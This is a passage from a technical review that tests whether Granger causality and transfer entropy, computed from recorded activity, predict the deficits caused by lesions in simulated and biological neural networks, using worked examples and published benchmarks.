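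The example also shows how a ranking can be wrong. Suppose the eye moves in two dimensions, with a separate input and motor unit for each. The target moves horizontally but never vertically, and the vertical motor unit is noisier, with a variance of 4. The vertical *F* is still 0.18, because scaling up all the vertical signals doesn't change the ratio of the two error variances. The horizontal input therefore ranks first in the causal graph. But 100 steps after a lesion, the mean squared error is 400 in the vertical direction and 200 in the horizontal.

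### What the lesion test establishes

Seth's result shows that, at least in this model, graphs computed from intact activity carried information about the effects of lesions. A network that steers a moving eye violates several of the conditions under which *F* gives the exact deficit, so the reported success suggests that the method can still be useful when those conditions fail.

It is less clear whether the causal graph was *necessary* for the prediction. Seth had access to the evolved wiring, and an input with a strong path to a motor output is an obvious candidate for a damaging lesion. To show that the graph adds something, the test needs cases where it disagrees with the wiring, such as a strongly connected input that never varies. If the target stays at one height and the vertical motor unit has no noise, the vertical input is constant. The wiring diagram shows a strong connection,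 but the causal graph correctly predicts that holding the input at its usual value does no harm, because it shows no link. If we add a little motor noise, the input becomes essential while *F* stays small, so the wiring diagram becomes the better guide. A convincing test would include inputs of both kinds.

The number of independent networks also matters. Networks from the same evolutionary run share ancestors and may have inherited the same solution, so lesioning ten of them could amount to testing one network ten times. If an analyst had to predict which of four inputs would do the most damage if lesioned, in each of five separately evolved networks, random guessing would get at least three right about one time in ten, but all five right only once in 1,024. Five separate runs would therefore be enough for a strong result if the method never failed, but not if it was right only slightly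 more often than wrong.

The fixation score also can't fall below zero, so two lesions that both make the eye lose the target for good will produce equal deficits in *t*, even if one sends the gaze off much faster. The experimenter could still rank the lesions by measuring how long fixation lasts after each one, or by weakening the inputs instead of silencing them.

### Darwin X and the causal core

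The head-and-eye model is small enough for an analyst to inspect every link. Darwin X, the robot with a simulated hippocampus, is harder to analyze. Its task was based on the water maze, in which a rat must remember the location of a hidden platform. As the robot explored, its hippocampal units began to respond at particular places, much like the "place cells" of rodents, because the network learned to associate sensory cues.

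Signals can reach CA1, a region of the hippocampus with many place cells, by two main routes. The perforant path runs there directly from the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, while the trisynaptic loop passes through two other hippocampal regions first. Granger analysis of the robot Darwin X found different functional pathways, whose influence shifted as the robot learned. This led to predictions that lesions can test about how each route affects place cells and behaviour. Evidence from rats in 2002 had already suggested that the direct route is enough to maintain place cells and place recognition.

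In their 2007 study, Seth and Edelman moved from whole regions to interactions between individual neuronal units. Their method works backwards from an output:

1. Choose a reference neuron and a moment at which it is active.
2. Find the neurons that connect to it and were active just before. Then find the active neurons that connect to those, and continue back for a few time steps. The result is the set of interactions that *could* have contributed to the output.
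3. Use Granger causality, computed from a longer recording, to test each of these interactions, and discard those that aren't significant.
4. Discard any remaining interactions that don't lead to the reference neuron through other significant interactions. What is left is the causal core.

For example, suppose neurons A and B both connect to the reference neuron R, C connects to A, and D connects to B. Suppose also that all four were active at the right times. In the Granger test, C → A, A → R and D → B are significant but B → R is not. D → B is then a dead end, because the influence of D stops at B. The core consists of C → A and A → R.

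The core includes C, which influences R through A and so would be missing from a list of R's direct inputs. The core implies that silencing C should affect R and that silencing D should not. Because the second step uses the wiring, the analysis does not infer links between neurons that have no physical connection. Common inputs remain a problem, since two connected neurons can also share a source.

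Seth and Edelman found that large sets of possible interactions contained comparatively small causal cores, and that the cores became smaller as Darwin X learned. They suggest that learning may select specific causal pathways from a large and varied repertoire. If so, a lesion chosen at random from the possible interactions would be more likely to hit the core early in learning. Later, it would usually miss, but a lesion that did hit might do more damage because there would be fewer alternative pathways.

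The shrinkage might also be due to shorter recordings. A robot that has learned where to go gets there sooner, which can shorten the recording and make weak interactions harder to detect. The recordings ranged from 450 to 4,994 time steps, and the smallest *F* that counts as significant is roughly inversely proportional to the length. An interaction in the shortest recording would therefore need to be about 11 times as strong as one in the longest to pass the same test. Seth and Edelman split each recording in two, repeated the analysis, and got qualitatively the same results. This is good evidence against a strong dependence on length, although halving a recording only changes the threshold by a factor of about two. Cutting all the recordings to 450 steps would be a stricter check.

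More routine behaviour could also shrink the core. If the trained robot takes nearly the same path every time, its signals vary less from trial to trial, and some interactions may become hard to detect even though the robot still depends on them, as with the visual input and the still target.

Only lesions can show whether the interactions in the core are the ones that matter. The abstract of the 2007 study reports none, so the core's small size and its shrinkage are best treated as findings about recorded activity. The obvious experiment would be to silence the connections in the core, restore them, and then silence an equal number of active connections outside it. The two sets should have similar strengths and distances from the reference neuron, because otherwise silencing the core might have a larger effect just because its connections are stronger or closer.

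To measure the deficit, this experiment would need to check both whether the reference neuron still fires at the right place, which the core is supposed to explain, and whether the robot still finds the platform. A lesion could silence one place cell but leave navigation intact because many others respond nearby, and that wouldn't count against the core.

### How strong is the evidence?

In the head-and-eye model, Seth compared the predictions with lesions, but the network was small. Darwin X had a much larger network, a physical body and a real environment, but the evidence for its causal cores comes from recordings. The successful predictions in the head-and-eye model don't validate these cores, because finding a core involves extra steps that the lesions didn't test.

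The studies also aren't independent. Seth was an author of all of them (Seth, in *Anil Seth publications*), and he did most of the work at the Neurosciences Institute in La Jolla, California, where Edelman also worked. One group can get a correct result, but its members are likely to share software and to prepare data and choose networks in similar ways. According to the repository entry for the 2005 paper, researchers had downloaded its toolbox more than fifty times, and its use was spreading to financial economics and bioinformatics. This shows that others found the method useful, but researchers can use the toolbox without running lesion tests.

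Later work with artificial networks has tested related ideas without repeating Seth's experiment. Fakhar and colleagues compared each node's contribution with its activity, not its Granger causality, so their study doesn't show whether *F* would be a better guide. Other researchers evolved small circuits to detect motion or locate sounds, then compared transfer entropy with the circuits' known logic and found that transfer entropy sometimes missed real influences. This tested the inferred links, but a direct replication would also lesion the inputs and check whether the predicted deficits occur.

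## How well do the inferred links match a network's real connections?

Since 2005, researchers have mostly tested inferred links without lesions. They record activity from a network whose wiring they know, infer the links, and count the false and missed ones. In a lesion study, an experimenter misled by these errors can silence a unit that doesn't affect the output, because of a false link, or overlook a unit whose loss does real damage, because of a missed one.

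Recall is the share of real connections that a method finds, and precision is the share of inferred links that are real. High precision is harder to achieve because most pairs of neurons have no connection. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 possible links are real. A method that finds 90 of them and wrongly reports 5% of the 9,900 that are not real has a recall of 90%, but its 495 false links reduce its precision to about 15%.

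### Chains of simulated neurons

Cadotte, DeMarse and colleagues (2008), in *Causal Measures of Structure and Plasticity in Simulated and Living Neural Networks*, began with a few simulated spiking neurons. They raised the strength of one connection from 0 to 75 millivolts and computed the pairwise *F* at each step. *F* hardly changed below 15 millivolts, rose steadily up to about 45, and then levelled off. It could therefore distinguish a weak connection from a strong one but couldn't rank two strong ones. That may not matter much for lesions, because a connection that already makes its target fire almost every time can't become much more important.

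They then connected five neurons in a chain, with the same strength at every step. The pairwise values grew along the chain because each neuron also passed on the influence of those before it:

| Real connection | Pairwise *F* | *F* after removing indirect influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 → 3 | 1.38 | 0.82 |
| 3 → 4 | 2.02 | 1.08 |
| 4 → 5 | 2.11 | 0.86 |

The pairwise analysis also produced six links that don't exist, with values from 0.38 to 1.25. Two of these were larger than the value for the real connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2, so no threshold could separate true links from false ones. The direction was right in every case, as no backward value exceeded 0.02. Conditional analysis removed all six false links. To get the last column, Cadotte and colleagues subtracted the indirect influence. For example, they subtracted the value for 1 → 3 from the value for 2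 → 3. This shortcut follows from Geweke's identity when the more distant neuron adds nothing once the nearer one is known.

A harder test used 100 neurons, all connected to one another. Most connections were weak, at 1 to 4 millivolts, but five neurons formed a chain with connections of 40 millivolts. The analysis used only the spikes of those five, and conditional Granger causality recovered the chain with no false links. It is less clear how well it recovered the strengths. Cadotte and colleagues describe them in the text as very similar to the true 40 millivolts, but in a figure caption as significantly underestimated further down the chain. The test was also made easier by the chain being at least ten times stronger than the typical connection around it, since those typical connections fall in the range where *F* barely responds.

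Cadotte and colleagues applied the method to living cultures of rat cortical neurons grown over a grid of 60 electrodes. They delivered a burst of electrical pulses to change the strength of the connections, then compared the change in *F* with the change in firing rate. The correlation for outgoing influence averaged 0.27 across eight cultures. Nobody knew how these neurons were wired, so the experiment can't show whether the links were correct. Cadotte and colleagues suggested lesioning the strongest causal sources as a follow-up, which would have tested the links.

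### A false link in the crab's pyloric circuit

The pyloric circuit of the crab *Cancer borealis*, which rhythmically drives part of the animal's stomach, is one of the few living circuits with a known wiring diagram. Three groups of neurons fire in turn: the pyloric dilator (PD), lateral pyloric (LP) and pyloric (PY) neurons. PD belongs to a pacemaker that sets the rhythm. Researchers worked out the connections in lobsters, partly by deleting cells, and the core of the circuit is the same in crabs. Five connections link the three groups. All are inhibitory, and none runs from PY to PD.

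Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, analysed recordings from four crabs. In each crab, the significant links formed a circle from PD to LP to PY and back to PD. The links from PD to LP and from LP to PY match real connections, but there is no real connection from PY to PD. The circle also leaves out the other three real connections.

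The false link comes from the rhythm. The pacemaker fires at its own pace, and PY always fires shortly before PD does, so PY's activity predicts the next PD burst without causing it. PD's own past would also predict the burst if the model covered a whole cycle, but Kispersky and colleagues limited the model to the last 400 milliseconds, about 40% of a cycle. They did this because, with a full cycle, each neuron's own past predicts its future so well that no other neuron can improve the prediction. A longer window might remove the false link, but it could also remove the real ones.

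To check this explanation, Kispersky and colleagues simulated three neurons with the same wiring but irregular firing. The false link disappeared. Four of the five real connections were significant, and the fifth narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06). They also analysed 84 models of the pyloric circuit, none of which had a connection from PY to PD. *F* for this missing connection averaged 0.22 in the 29 models with a normal rhythm and 0.15 in the 55 with an abnormal one.

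The same 84 models showed no relationship between the strength of a connection and its *F*. For each of the five real connections, strength explained at most 5% of the variation in *F*. This seems to contradict the smooth curve that Cadotte and colleagues found, but they had changed one connection while the receiving neuron stayed the same. In the pyloric models the receiving neurons differed too. LP and PY fire as they rebound from inhibition, and their own electrical properties help to determine when. *F* combines the effect of the connection with the response of the receiving neuron, so a weak connection to a responsive neuron can have the same *F* as a strong connection to an unresponsive one. (The 84 models are 12 circuits, each simulated at seven temperatures, so they provide less independent evidence than the number suggests.)

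Combining the two could even help predict lesion effects, because silencing a neuron also acts through the neurons that receive its signals. *F* might therefore predict the deficit better than connection strength does, but Kispersky and colleagues didn't test this by silencing neurons in their models. The false link is a more obvious problem, because it suggests that PY drives the pacemaker directly, whereas any effect of silencing PY would have to reach PD through LP. In *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, Srinivasan and Stevens (2011) expect the same error in other rhythm-generating circuits and think that redundant neurons make the problem worse in vertebrates.

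*On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate* (Pelle, Piermaria and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit on interpreting the size of *F* in simulated brain rhythms. The study used models that represent the average activity of whole populations of neurons. Granger causality detected relative changes in connectivity, but its absolute value depended on which rhythm the regions transmitted and how active they were. It is therefore safer to compare one link before and after a change than to compare two links in the same recording, but ranking lesions requires the second comparison.

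### When neither input predicts the output alone

Other errors have nothing to do with rhythm. The exclusive-or function, or XOR, gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose that the inputs X and Y are independent tosses of a fair coin and that Z is their XOR one step later:

| X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether X is 0 or 1. Knowing X alone leaves the uncertainty about Z at one bit, so the pairwise transfer entropy from X to Z is 1 − 1 = 0. The same is true of Y. But X and Y together determine Z, so the conditional transfer entropy is one bit, as in the earlier example of multiplying two coin tosses (the same function with +1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1). Transfer entropy therefore misses these inputs only when it is computed for one input at a time.

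Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, calculated pairwise transfer entropy for all 16 functions, or gates, that turn two binary inputs into one binary output. The table shows three of them. COPY repeats X, and AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. We can add the conditional values and the deficit from silencing X by holding it at 0:

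| Gate | Pairwise transfer entropy from X (bits) | Conditional transfer entropy from X (bits) | Accuracy lost when X is silenced (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| AND | 0.31 | 0.5 | 25 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 50 |

The pairwise measure ranks the AND input above the XOR input, although silencing the XOR input does twice as much damage. The conditional measure ranks them correctly, and each bit corresponds to a loss of 50 points. In these noise-free gates, the conditional transfer entropy equals the probability that X affects the output. Silencing X by holding it at 0 gives it the wrong value half the time, so the deficit is half that probability.

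To see how much this matters in networks that do something useful, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved networks of 16 binary neurons joined by two-input gates. One task was to tell from two light sensors whether an object was moving one way, the other way, or not at all. The other was to tell from two "ears" which of five directions a sound came from. They ran evolution 100 times per task, which produced 98 perfect motion detectors and 71 perfect sound locators. They recorded each network's activity for every possible input, computed the pairwise transfer entropy between all its neurons, and compared the results with the influences implied by its gates. They counted any value above zero as a link.

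| | Motion detection | Sound localization |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences found per network | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False links per network | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| Recall | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Absent influences wrongly reported | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Precision, calculated from the first two rows | 46% | 38% |

In both tasks, most of the reported links were false. Some ran backwards, which Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute to repeating signals, much as in the crab. These errors occurred even though the neurons had no noise, the recordings covered all of them, and a history of one step was known to be enough.

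The networks also differed in how often they combined inputs in ways that a pairwise measure partly misses. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami calculated from the gates alone that pairwise transfer entropy would capture 3.31 bits of information flow in the average motion detector and miss at least 1.33. In the average sound locator, it would capture 3.95 bits and miss at least 2.39. The method's accuracy on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

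Tehrani-Saleh and Adami lesioned their networks by removing each gate in turn, then measured performance again. They found that about five of the eight gates in the average motion detector were essential, compared with seven of nine in the average sound locator. But they used these lesions to choose which gates to analyse, and didn't check whether transfer entropy predicted the size of the deficits. They could have checked this with little more than the data they already had.

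### Strong feedback and multiple stable states

Conditional analysis is supposed to remove links between neurons that are merely active together. *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020) showed that sophisticated methods can fail at this even with unlimited data from every cell in the circuit. In networks with strong feedback, where many neurons are highly correlated, the methods tended to infer connections between correlated neurons that were not connected. The error arises when the statistical model doesn't match the way the neurons respond, and Das and Fiete consider some mismatch inevitable with real data.

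A mismatch between the model and a neuron's response can create a false link. In a small example, neuron A takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, independently at each step. One step later, C is 1 if A was active and 0 otherwise, plus noise of variance 1/18. B has no connection to C, but it is 1 whenever A is active and 0 otherwise. A straight line can't fit C's all-or-nothing response to A, and the misfit adds another 1/18 to the error variance. Including B in the model removes this extra error, because B matches the shape of C's response. The conditional *F* from B to C is therefore ln 2, or 0.69, however long the recording. The conditional *F* from A to C is zero, because A adds nothing once B is in the model. The analysis therefore wrongly predicts that lesioning B would affect C and that lesioning A would not. Conditional transfer entropy would remove the false link from B, but it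 would still miss the real link from A, because B contains everything about A that C responds to.

Das and Fiete suggest briefly pushing the circuit far from its usual state with a simple input that suppresses activity, then inferring the connections from the activity that follows. This might reduce the bias, but the experimenter would no longer rely only on recordings of undisturbed behaviour. The intervention is still much milder than lesioning the units one at a time.

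Networks that settle into one of several stable states pose a different problem, because they don't use all of their connections during any single recording. Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2024), in *Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity of a multistable and dynamic…*, tested conditional Granger causality on a model of choosing between left and right. The model has two units for weighing evidence, two for producing movement, one for inhibition, and one for tracking uncertainty. They ran 2,000 trials at each level of difficulty and analysed the activity in short overlapping windows.

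The links showed up best when the evidence for left and right was almost equal. On easy trials, one side won so quickly that parts of the network had little effect. The results also differed between correct and wrong choices. The links between the inhibitory unit and the uncertainty unit had values below 0.5 on correct trials and about 1.9 on errors, although the wiring was the same. Asadpour and Wong-Lin recovered most of the network's connections by combining the graphs from both outcomes and from different phases of the decision. Some of the inferred links were still false, mainly because of indirect influence, and some real connections were missing because their units were barely active.

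Combining graphs makes sense for recovering the wiring. For predicting the effects of lesions, it may be better to keep the graphs separate, since silencing a unit that is inactive on easy trials might impair performance only on difficult ones. The prediction would then have to specify the type of trial as well as the unit.

### Two recent benchmarks

The strongest recent result is in *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons using a continuous-time estimator of transfer entropy*, by Shorten, Priesemann and colleagues (2025). In Friston, Moran and Seth's terms, these "effective networks" are directed functional networks. The estimator uses the intervals between spikes instead of dividing time into many small steps, which leaves enough data to condition on several neurons at once. For each target neuron, the algorithm repeatedly adds the source with the highest transfer entropy conditional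 on the sources already chosen, and stops when no remaining source is significant.

One test used simulated networks of 50 neurons, each with three excitatory and two inhibitory inputs. When the neurons fired fairly independently, recall and precision were both close to 100% once each target had fired 3,000 times. Greater synchrony reduced recall only for inhibitory connections, and precision stayed high. When all the neurons fire together, an inhibitory neuron tends to fire at about the same time as its target, so it looks excitatory until the analysis accounts for the excitatory inputs.

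Other methods did much worse on the same networks. In the more synchronous ones, pairwise transfer entropy found about 60% of the real connections before false links began to dominate. A neural network trained to infer connections mostly had a precision of 10% to 20%, compared with about 10% for random guessing. In the most synchronous networks, a standard regression model for spikes reported almost half of all possible connections as real, even though Shorten and colleagues had used the real connections to tune it.

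However, the step-by-step search can miss inputs that are informative only in combination. If a target computes the XOR of two independent fair inputs, neither is informative at the first step, so the search stops before testing them together. Shorten and colleagues also expect the inferred network to match the causal one only under ideal conditions, above all when the recording includes every neuron involved.

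Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, used larger networks and a wider range of activity. They simulated 512 neurons in 64 small modules, modelled on cultures grown on patterned surfaces. They varied the average length of the neurons' axons (the fibres that carry their signals), the strength of excitation, and the amount of noise. They computed a version of transfer entropy for every ordered pair of neurons from 200 seconds of activity, and kept the links that scored above a chosen threshold.

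| Average axon length | Best recall, lowest threshold | Best precision, lowest threshold | Best recall, highest threshold | Best precision, highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | 90% | 16% | 74% | 43% |
| 0.7 mm | 87% | 19% | 62% | 47% |
| 1.5 mm | 77% | 23% | 43% | 53% |
| 3.0 mm | 66% | 22% | 26% | 48% |

Each figure is the best that Barjuan and colleagues found across all settings for excitation and noise, so the recall and precision in a row may come from different settings. At best, barely half of the inferred links were real, but this is still far better than chance, since only 1% to 4% of the possible connections existed. Recovery was generally best when activity was neither highly synchronized nor mostly random, and when the number of neurons firing together varied most, although this second pattern was weak in the most modular networks.

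The two benchmarks differ in network size, activity and method, so we can't attribute the gap between them to any one cause. But Shorten and colleagues' own comparison shows that conditioning makes a large difference when everything else stays the same. In the networks of Barjuan and colleagues, the same wiring can yield a good map in one state of activity and a poor one in another, so the timing of the measurement matters when planning lesions.

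Overall accuracy may not be the right score for choosing lesions, because an experimenter will lesion only a few units at the top of the list. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) compares several methods on recordings of 80 neurons from the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring is known. Granger causality and the study's new method performed similarly on the benchmark, but their rankings of the links correlated at only 0.10. Their top 100 links had eight in common, compared with the one or two expected by chance, so an experimenter would make mostly different lesions depending on the method used.

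### Stokes and Purdon's objections

Stokes and Purdon (2017) objected that Granger causality estimates in neuroscience can be severely biased or vary widely from one recording to the next, and that even good estimates do not reveal the mechanism by which a system works. Barnett, Barrett and Seth replied in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience* (2018) that better estimators had already solved the first problem and that the second objection rests on a misunderstanding of what the method measures.

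The first objection is to fitting the full and restricted models separately. Even if a few past steps are enough for the full model, the restricted model may need infinitely many. Suppose that *x* keeps 90% of its value from each step to the next and receives new noise of variance 1, and that *y* equals the previous value of *x* plus its own noise of variance 1. One past step is enough to predict *y* if the model includes *x*. Without *x*, every earlier value of *y* helps a little, because each contains a noisy trace of *x*. The correct *F* is 0.91, but a restricted model with one past step gives 0.99 even with unlimited data. Adding more steps reduces this bias but requires estimating more coefficients, which makes the result less stable.

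Fitting only the full model and deriving the restricted one from it mathematically avoids the exaggerated bias and variance. Barnett and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated recordings of a three-unit example from Stokes and Purdon's paper, and only some ordinary sampling error remained. They point out that their newer toolbox already worked this way. Their case on this point is convincing, at least for linear systems like the example. They acknowledge that statistics that change over time, nonlinearity, outside influences, measurement noise and sampling rates still cause difficulties.

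On the second objection, both sides agree that, mathematically, Granger causality depends on the sending unit and the connection, but not on the internal dynamics of the receiving unit. Stokes and Purdon find this odd in a measure meant to explain effects. Barnett and colleagues reply that it measures directed functional connectivity, or information flow, and was never meant to recover a mechanism. They say researchers who want the mechanism should use methods that model it explicitly, such as dynamic causal modelling.

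This is a reasonable defence of the measure, but it concedes a lot for lesion prediction, because the effect of a lesion *does* depend on the receiving unit. Suppose that

*y*(*t*) = *b* *y*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t* − 1) + noise of variance 1,

where *x* is white noise of variance 1 and *b* is the share of its own value that *y* keeps from one step to the next. *F* from *x* to *y* is ln 2 whatever the value of *b*. But silencing *x* changes *y* by a mean squared amount of 1/(1 − *b*²), which is 1 if *b* is 0 and about 5.3 if *b* is 0.9. In the second case, *y* accumulates the missing input over many steps.

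When several white-noise inputs drive the same output, the output's dynamics don't change their ranking, because they multiply all the effects by the same factor. Comparisons between outputs are less reliable, because two inputs with identical values of *F* can cause very different deficits if one drives a unit whose activity decays quickly and the other drives a unit whose activity decays slowly. A better estimator won't help, because *F* is already exact in this example.

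Barnett and colleagues recommend Granger causality for exploration because it needs few assumptions about how the data arose, whereas dynamic causal modelling can compare only a limited set of well-defined hypotheses. An experimenter could likewise use *F* to choose candidate inputs and then lesion them, or simulate the lesions in an explicit model of the circuit. Seth's successful predictions would then be evidence about the networks he tested, but the definition of Granger causality does not guarantee the same success in other networks.

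## When does a strong causal link fail to predict a deficit?

Even a perfect estimate of *F* can give a wrong prediction of the deficit. *F* describes how activity varies while a network works normally, but a lesion puts the network in a state it may never enter otherwise. The network can therefore be unharmed by losing an input with a large *F*, or severely impaired by losing one whose *F* is zero.

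### Three changes to the two-input example

In the earlier example, two independent inputs drove one output, and a lesion raised the squared error by exactly the noise variance times (e<sup>*F*</sup> − 1). Small changes to the example break this rule. In each case below, the output noise still has variance 1, the task is still to produce the noise-free output, and silencing an input still means holding it at 0.

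| Change | *F* | Rise in error predicted from *F* | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant inputs, conditional analysis | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Redundant inputs, pairwise analysis | 0.693 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Steady input | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hidden common cause | 0.693 | 1 | 0 |

In the redundant case, both inputs equal the same signal, which has a variance of 1, and each has a weight of 0.5. Leaving *x*<sub>1</sub> out of the regression doesn't increase the error, because the refitted model doubles the weight on *x*<sub>2</sub>. The lesioned network can't double that weight, so it loses half the signal and its error rises by 0.5² = 0.25. The pairwise analysis overestimates this increase because it attributes the whole signal to each input. It predicts an increase of 1, which is correct only when both inputs are silenced together.

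Averaging the two predictions wouldn't help, because the recordings don't contain the answer. Any two weights that add up to 1 produce the same output:

| Weights on *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> | Rise after silencing *x*<sub>1</sub> | Rise after silencing *x*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and −1 | 4 | 1 |

Friston and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry in models of brain dynamics. A model's parameters determine the statistics of its activity, but many combinations of parameters can produce the same statistics, so one can't calculate the parameters from the statistics.

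Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, defend a Granger causality of zero for redundant variables. Critics had objected to this value in a system where the past of one variable fully determined another. Barrett and Barnett argue that such a variable has no *independent* influence, so zero is the consistent answer. This is right if "effect" means a reduction in prediction error, as it does in their paper. But the zero doesn't predict the effect of a lesion, since *x*<sub>1</sub> adds no independent information in any row of the table, yet silencing it raises the error by 0.25, 1 or 4.

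The steady input is a third input that always equals 2 and has a weight of 1. Since it never varies, it can't help predict variation in the output. Silencing it shifts the output by 2 at every step, which adds 4 to the squared error. That is more than the loss from silencing both of the original inputs.

A steady input can matter even more to a unit with a threshold. Suppose a unit switches on only when its total input reaches 2, and it receives a steady 1 plus a signal that is either 0 or 1. The unit copies the signal, but without the steady input it never switches on, even though that input carried no information about when to do so. An analyst can spot steady inputs in the raw recording, but can't estimate their weights because the inputs never change.

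The hidden common cause is a linear version of the fork from the first section. An unrecorded signal drives *x* now and *y* one step later. *F* from *x* to *y* is the same as for *x*<sub>1</sub> in the original example, but silencing *x* has no effect on *y*. The error remains when *x* is an imperfect copy of the hidden signal. Adding noise of variance 1 to *x* lowers *F* to 0.288, which still predicts a rise of 0.5.

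### Feedback through the body and the world

A network that controls a body helps to produce its own inputs, and a lesion changes the inputs that arrive afterwards. Consider a robot that has to stay upright. Its lean changes according to

lean(*t* + 1) = 1.1 lean(*t*) − command(*t*) + noise of variance 1,

so without a command from the motor unit, any lean grows by 10% per step. A well-tuned motor unit sends a command of exactly 1.1 times the current lean. This cancels the growth, and the next lean is pure noise. Nothing in the recording predicts it, so *F* from the command to the lean is zero in both pairwise and conditional analysis. If we silence the motor unit, the mean squared lean rises from 1 to 2.21 after one step and to 256 after 20.

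If the motor unit adds noise of its own, with a variance of 0.1, *F* rises to ln 1.1, or about 0.095. This value comes entirely from that noise, and the corrections that keep the robot upright still contribute nothing to it.

Chicharro and Ledberg explain why loops make it hard to separate one part's effect from another's. They say that *x* has a "natural causal effect" on *y* only if observing *x* at a value and setting it to that value lead to the same distribution of *y*. This requires that there be no causal path from *y* back to *x* and no common driver of the two. When two parts of a system influence each other, it is unclear how much of one part's effect originates there and how much is a delayed result of the other part's earlier activity. Their example is the primary visual cortex, whose responses depend on feedback from a higher visual area that in turn depends on the primary visual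 cortex.

Some researchers conclude that it often makes no sense to ask how much one brain region affects another during natural activity. A lesion does have a definite effect, because the experimenter can break the loop between the regions and measure performance, but that measurement describes a system without the loop.

### Strong links that don't affect the task

An input can have a genuine, strong effect on an output without affecting the score. Suppose an animal goes right if *y* is positive and left if it is negative, where

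*y*(*t*) = 3*c*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t* − 1) + noise.

The cue *c* is +1 or −1 with equal probability and indicates the correct side. The input *x* is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, and the noise is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5. *F* from *x* to *y* is ln 17 (2.83), about four times the value for *x*<sub>1</sub> in the original example. But the sum of *x* and the noise never exceeds 2.5 in magnitude, so it can't reverse the choice. Silencing *x* leaves accuracy at 100%, while silencing the cue reduces it to 50%.

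A simple remedy in this case is to compute *F* onto the choice itself instead of onto *y*, which gives a value of zero for *x*. The problem is harder to fix when the relevant processing happens in muscles or parts of the nervous system that nobody has recorded.

Fakhar and colleagues examined how such downstream processing makes a unit's contribution differ from its activity. They first gave a hypothetical neuron 30 sine waves as inputs and calculated each input's contribution by averaging over many combinations of lesions. When the neuron simply added its inputs, each contribution was identical to the input's activity. When the neuron also doubled the sum, the contributions doubled. When it passed the sum through the hyperbolic tangent, a function that squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1, the contributions no longer had a simple relationship to the activity.

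The function acts on the sum of the inputs, so the effect of one input depends on the others. An input of 1 raises the output by 0.76 if the other inputs add up to 0, but by only 0.004 if they add up to 3. An analyst who knows only that input's activity can't tell how much it raises the output.

Fakhar and colleagues' main test used the small recurrent network described in the first section. It had 36 units with fixed random connections, and only the weights from these units to the output were trained. After training, the network took its own output as input, so silencing one unit changed what the others received. For some units, activity and contribution rose and fell together, while for others they moved in opposite directions or were uncorrelated. Three units with very similar activity had quite different contributions. They also found a mismatch between activity and contribution in a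 second network, which produced waves of adjustable frequency.

This evidence counts more heavily against ranking units by activity than against ranking them by *F*. As Barrett and Barnett point out, rescaling the signals doesn't change *F*, so a nearly silent unit can still have a large *F* if its tiny fluctuations predict the output. But a large *F* may not predict a deficit when the downstream processing is more complex than rescaling, such as a hyperbolic tangent or a choice rule that ignores most of the variation in *y*.

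The ranking also depends on what the experimenter measures. Fakhar and colleagues decomposed the output signal, but they note that the same method can decompose a performance score, and they suggest comparing the two rankings. In the choice example, *x* would contribute substantially to the signal but nothing to accuracy.

### Measures built on intervention

One response to these failures is to define the strength of a link by what happens when someone sets a unit's value. Ay and Polani (2006) did this in *Information Flows in Causal Networks* with a measure called information flow. They compare injecting random values into a unit to tracing a river with a dye that doesn't normally occur in it. If the dye turns up downstream, water must have flowed there.

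The information flow from A to B, with a set of other units S held at chosen values, is

*I*(A → B | do(S)) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p*(*s*) Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p*(*a* | do(*s*)) Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *p*(*b* | do(*a*, *s*)) log<sub>2</sub> [*p*(*b* | do(*a*, *s*)) / *q*(*b* | *s*)],

where *q*(*b* | *s*) = Σ<sub>*a′*</sub> *p*(*a′* | do(*s*)) *p*(*b* | do(*a′*, *s*)).

To compute the flow, one sets S to *s*, then sets A to random values, using the frequencies with which A would take them under that setting, and measures how much information B carries about A. One then averages the result over the usual frequencies of *s*. In the formula, *q* is the distribution of B averaged over the values of A. If setting A makes no difference to B, the fraction is always 1 and the flow is zero. The formula resembles the one for conditional mutual information, on which transfer entropy is based, but uses the probabilities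 that result from setting units instead of observing them.

Ay and Polani illustrate the difference with a fair coin, W, whose result X and Y both copy. A fourth unit, Z, receives signals from X and Y. In one version, Z simply copies X. In the other, Z copies X when X and Y agree and takes a random value when they disagree. X and Y never disagree in the intact network, so both versions produce the same recordings. We can add the deficit from silencing X if the task is for Z to match W:

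| | Z always copies X | Z is random when X and Y disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Information between X and Z, given Y | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow from X to Z, with Y set | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |
| Accuracy lost when X is held at 0 | 50 points | 25 points |

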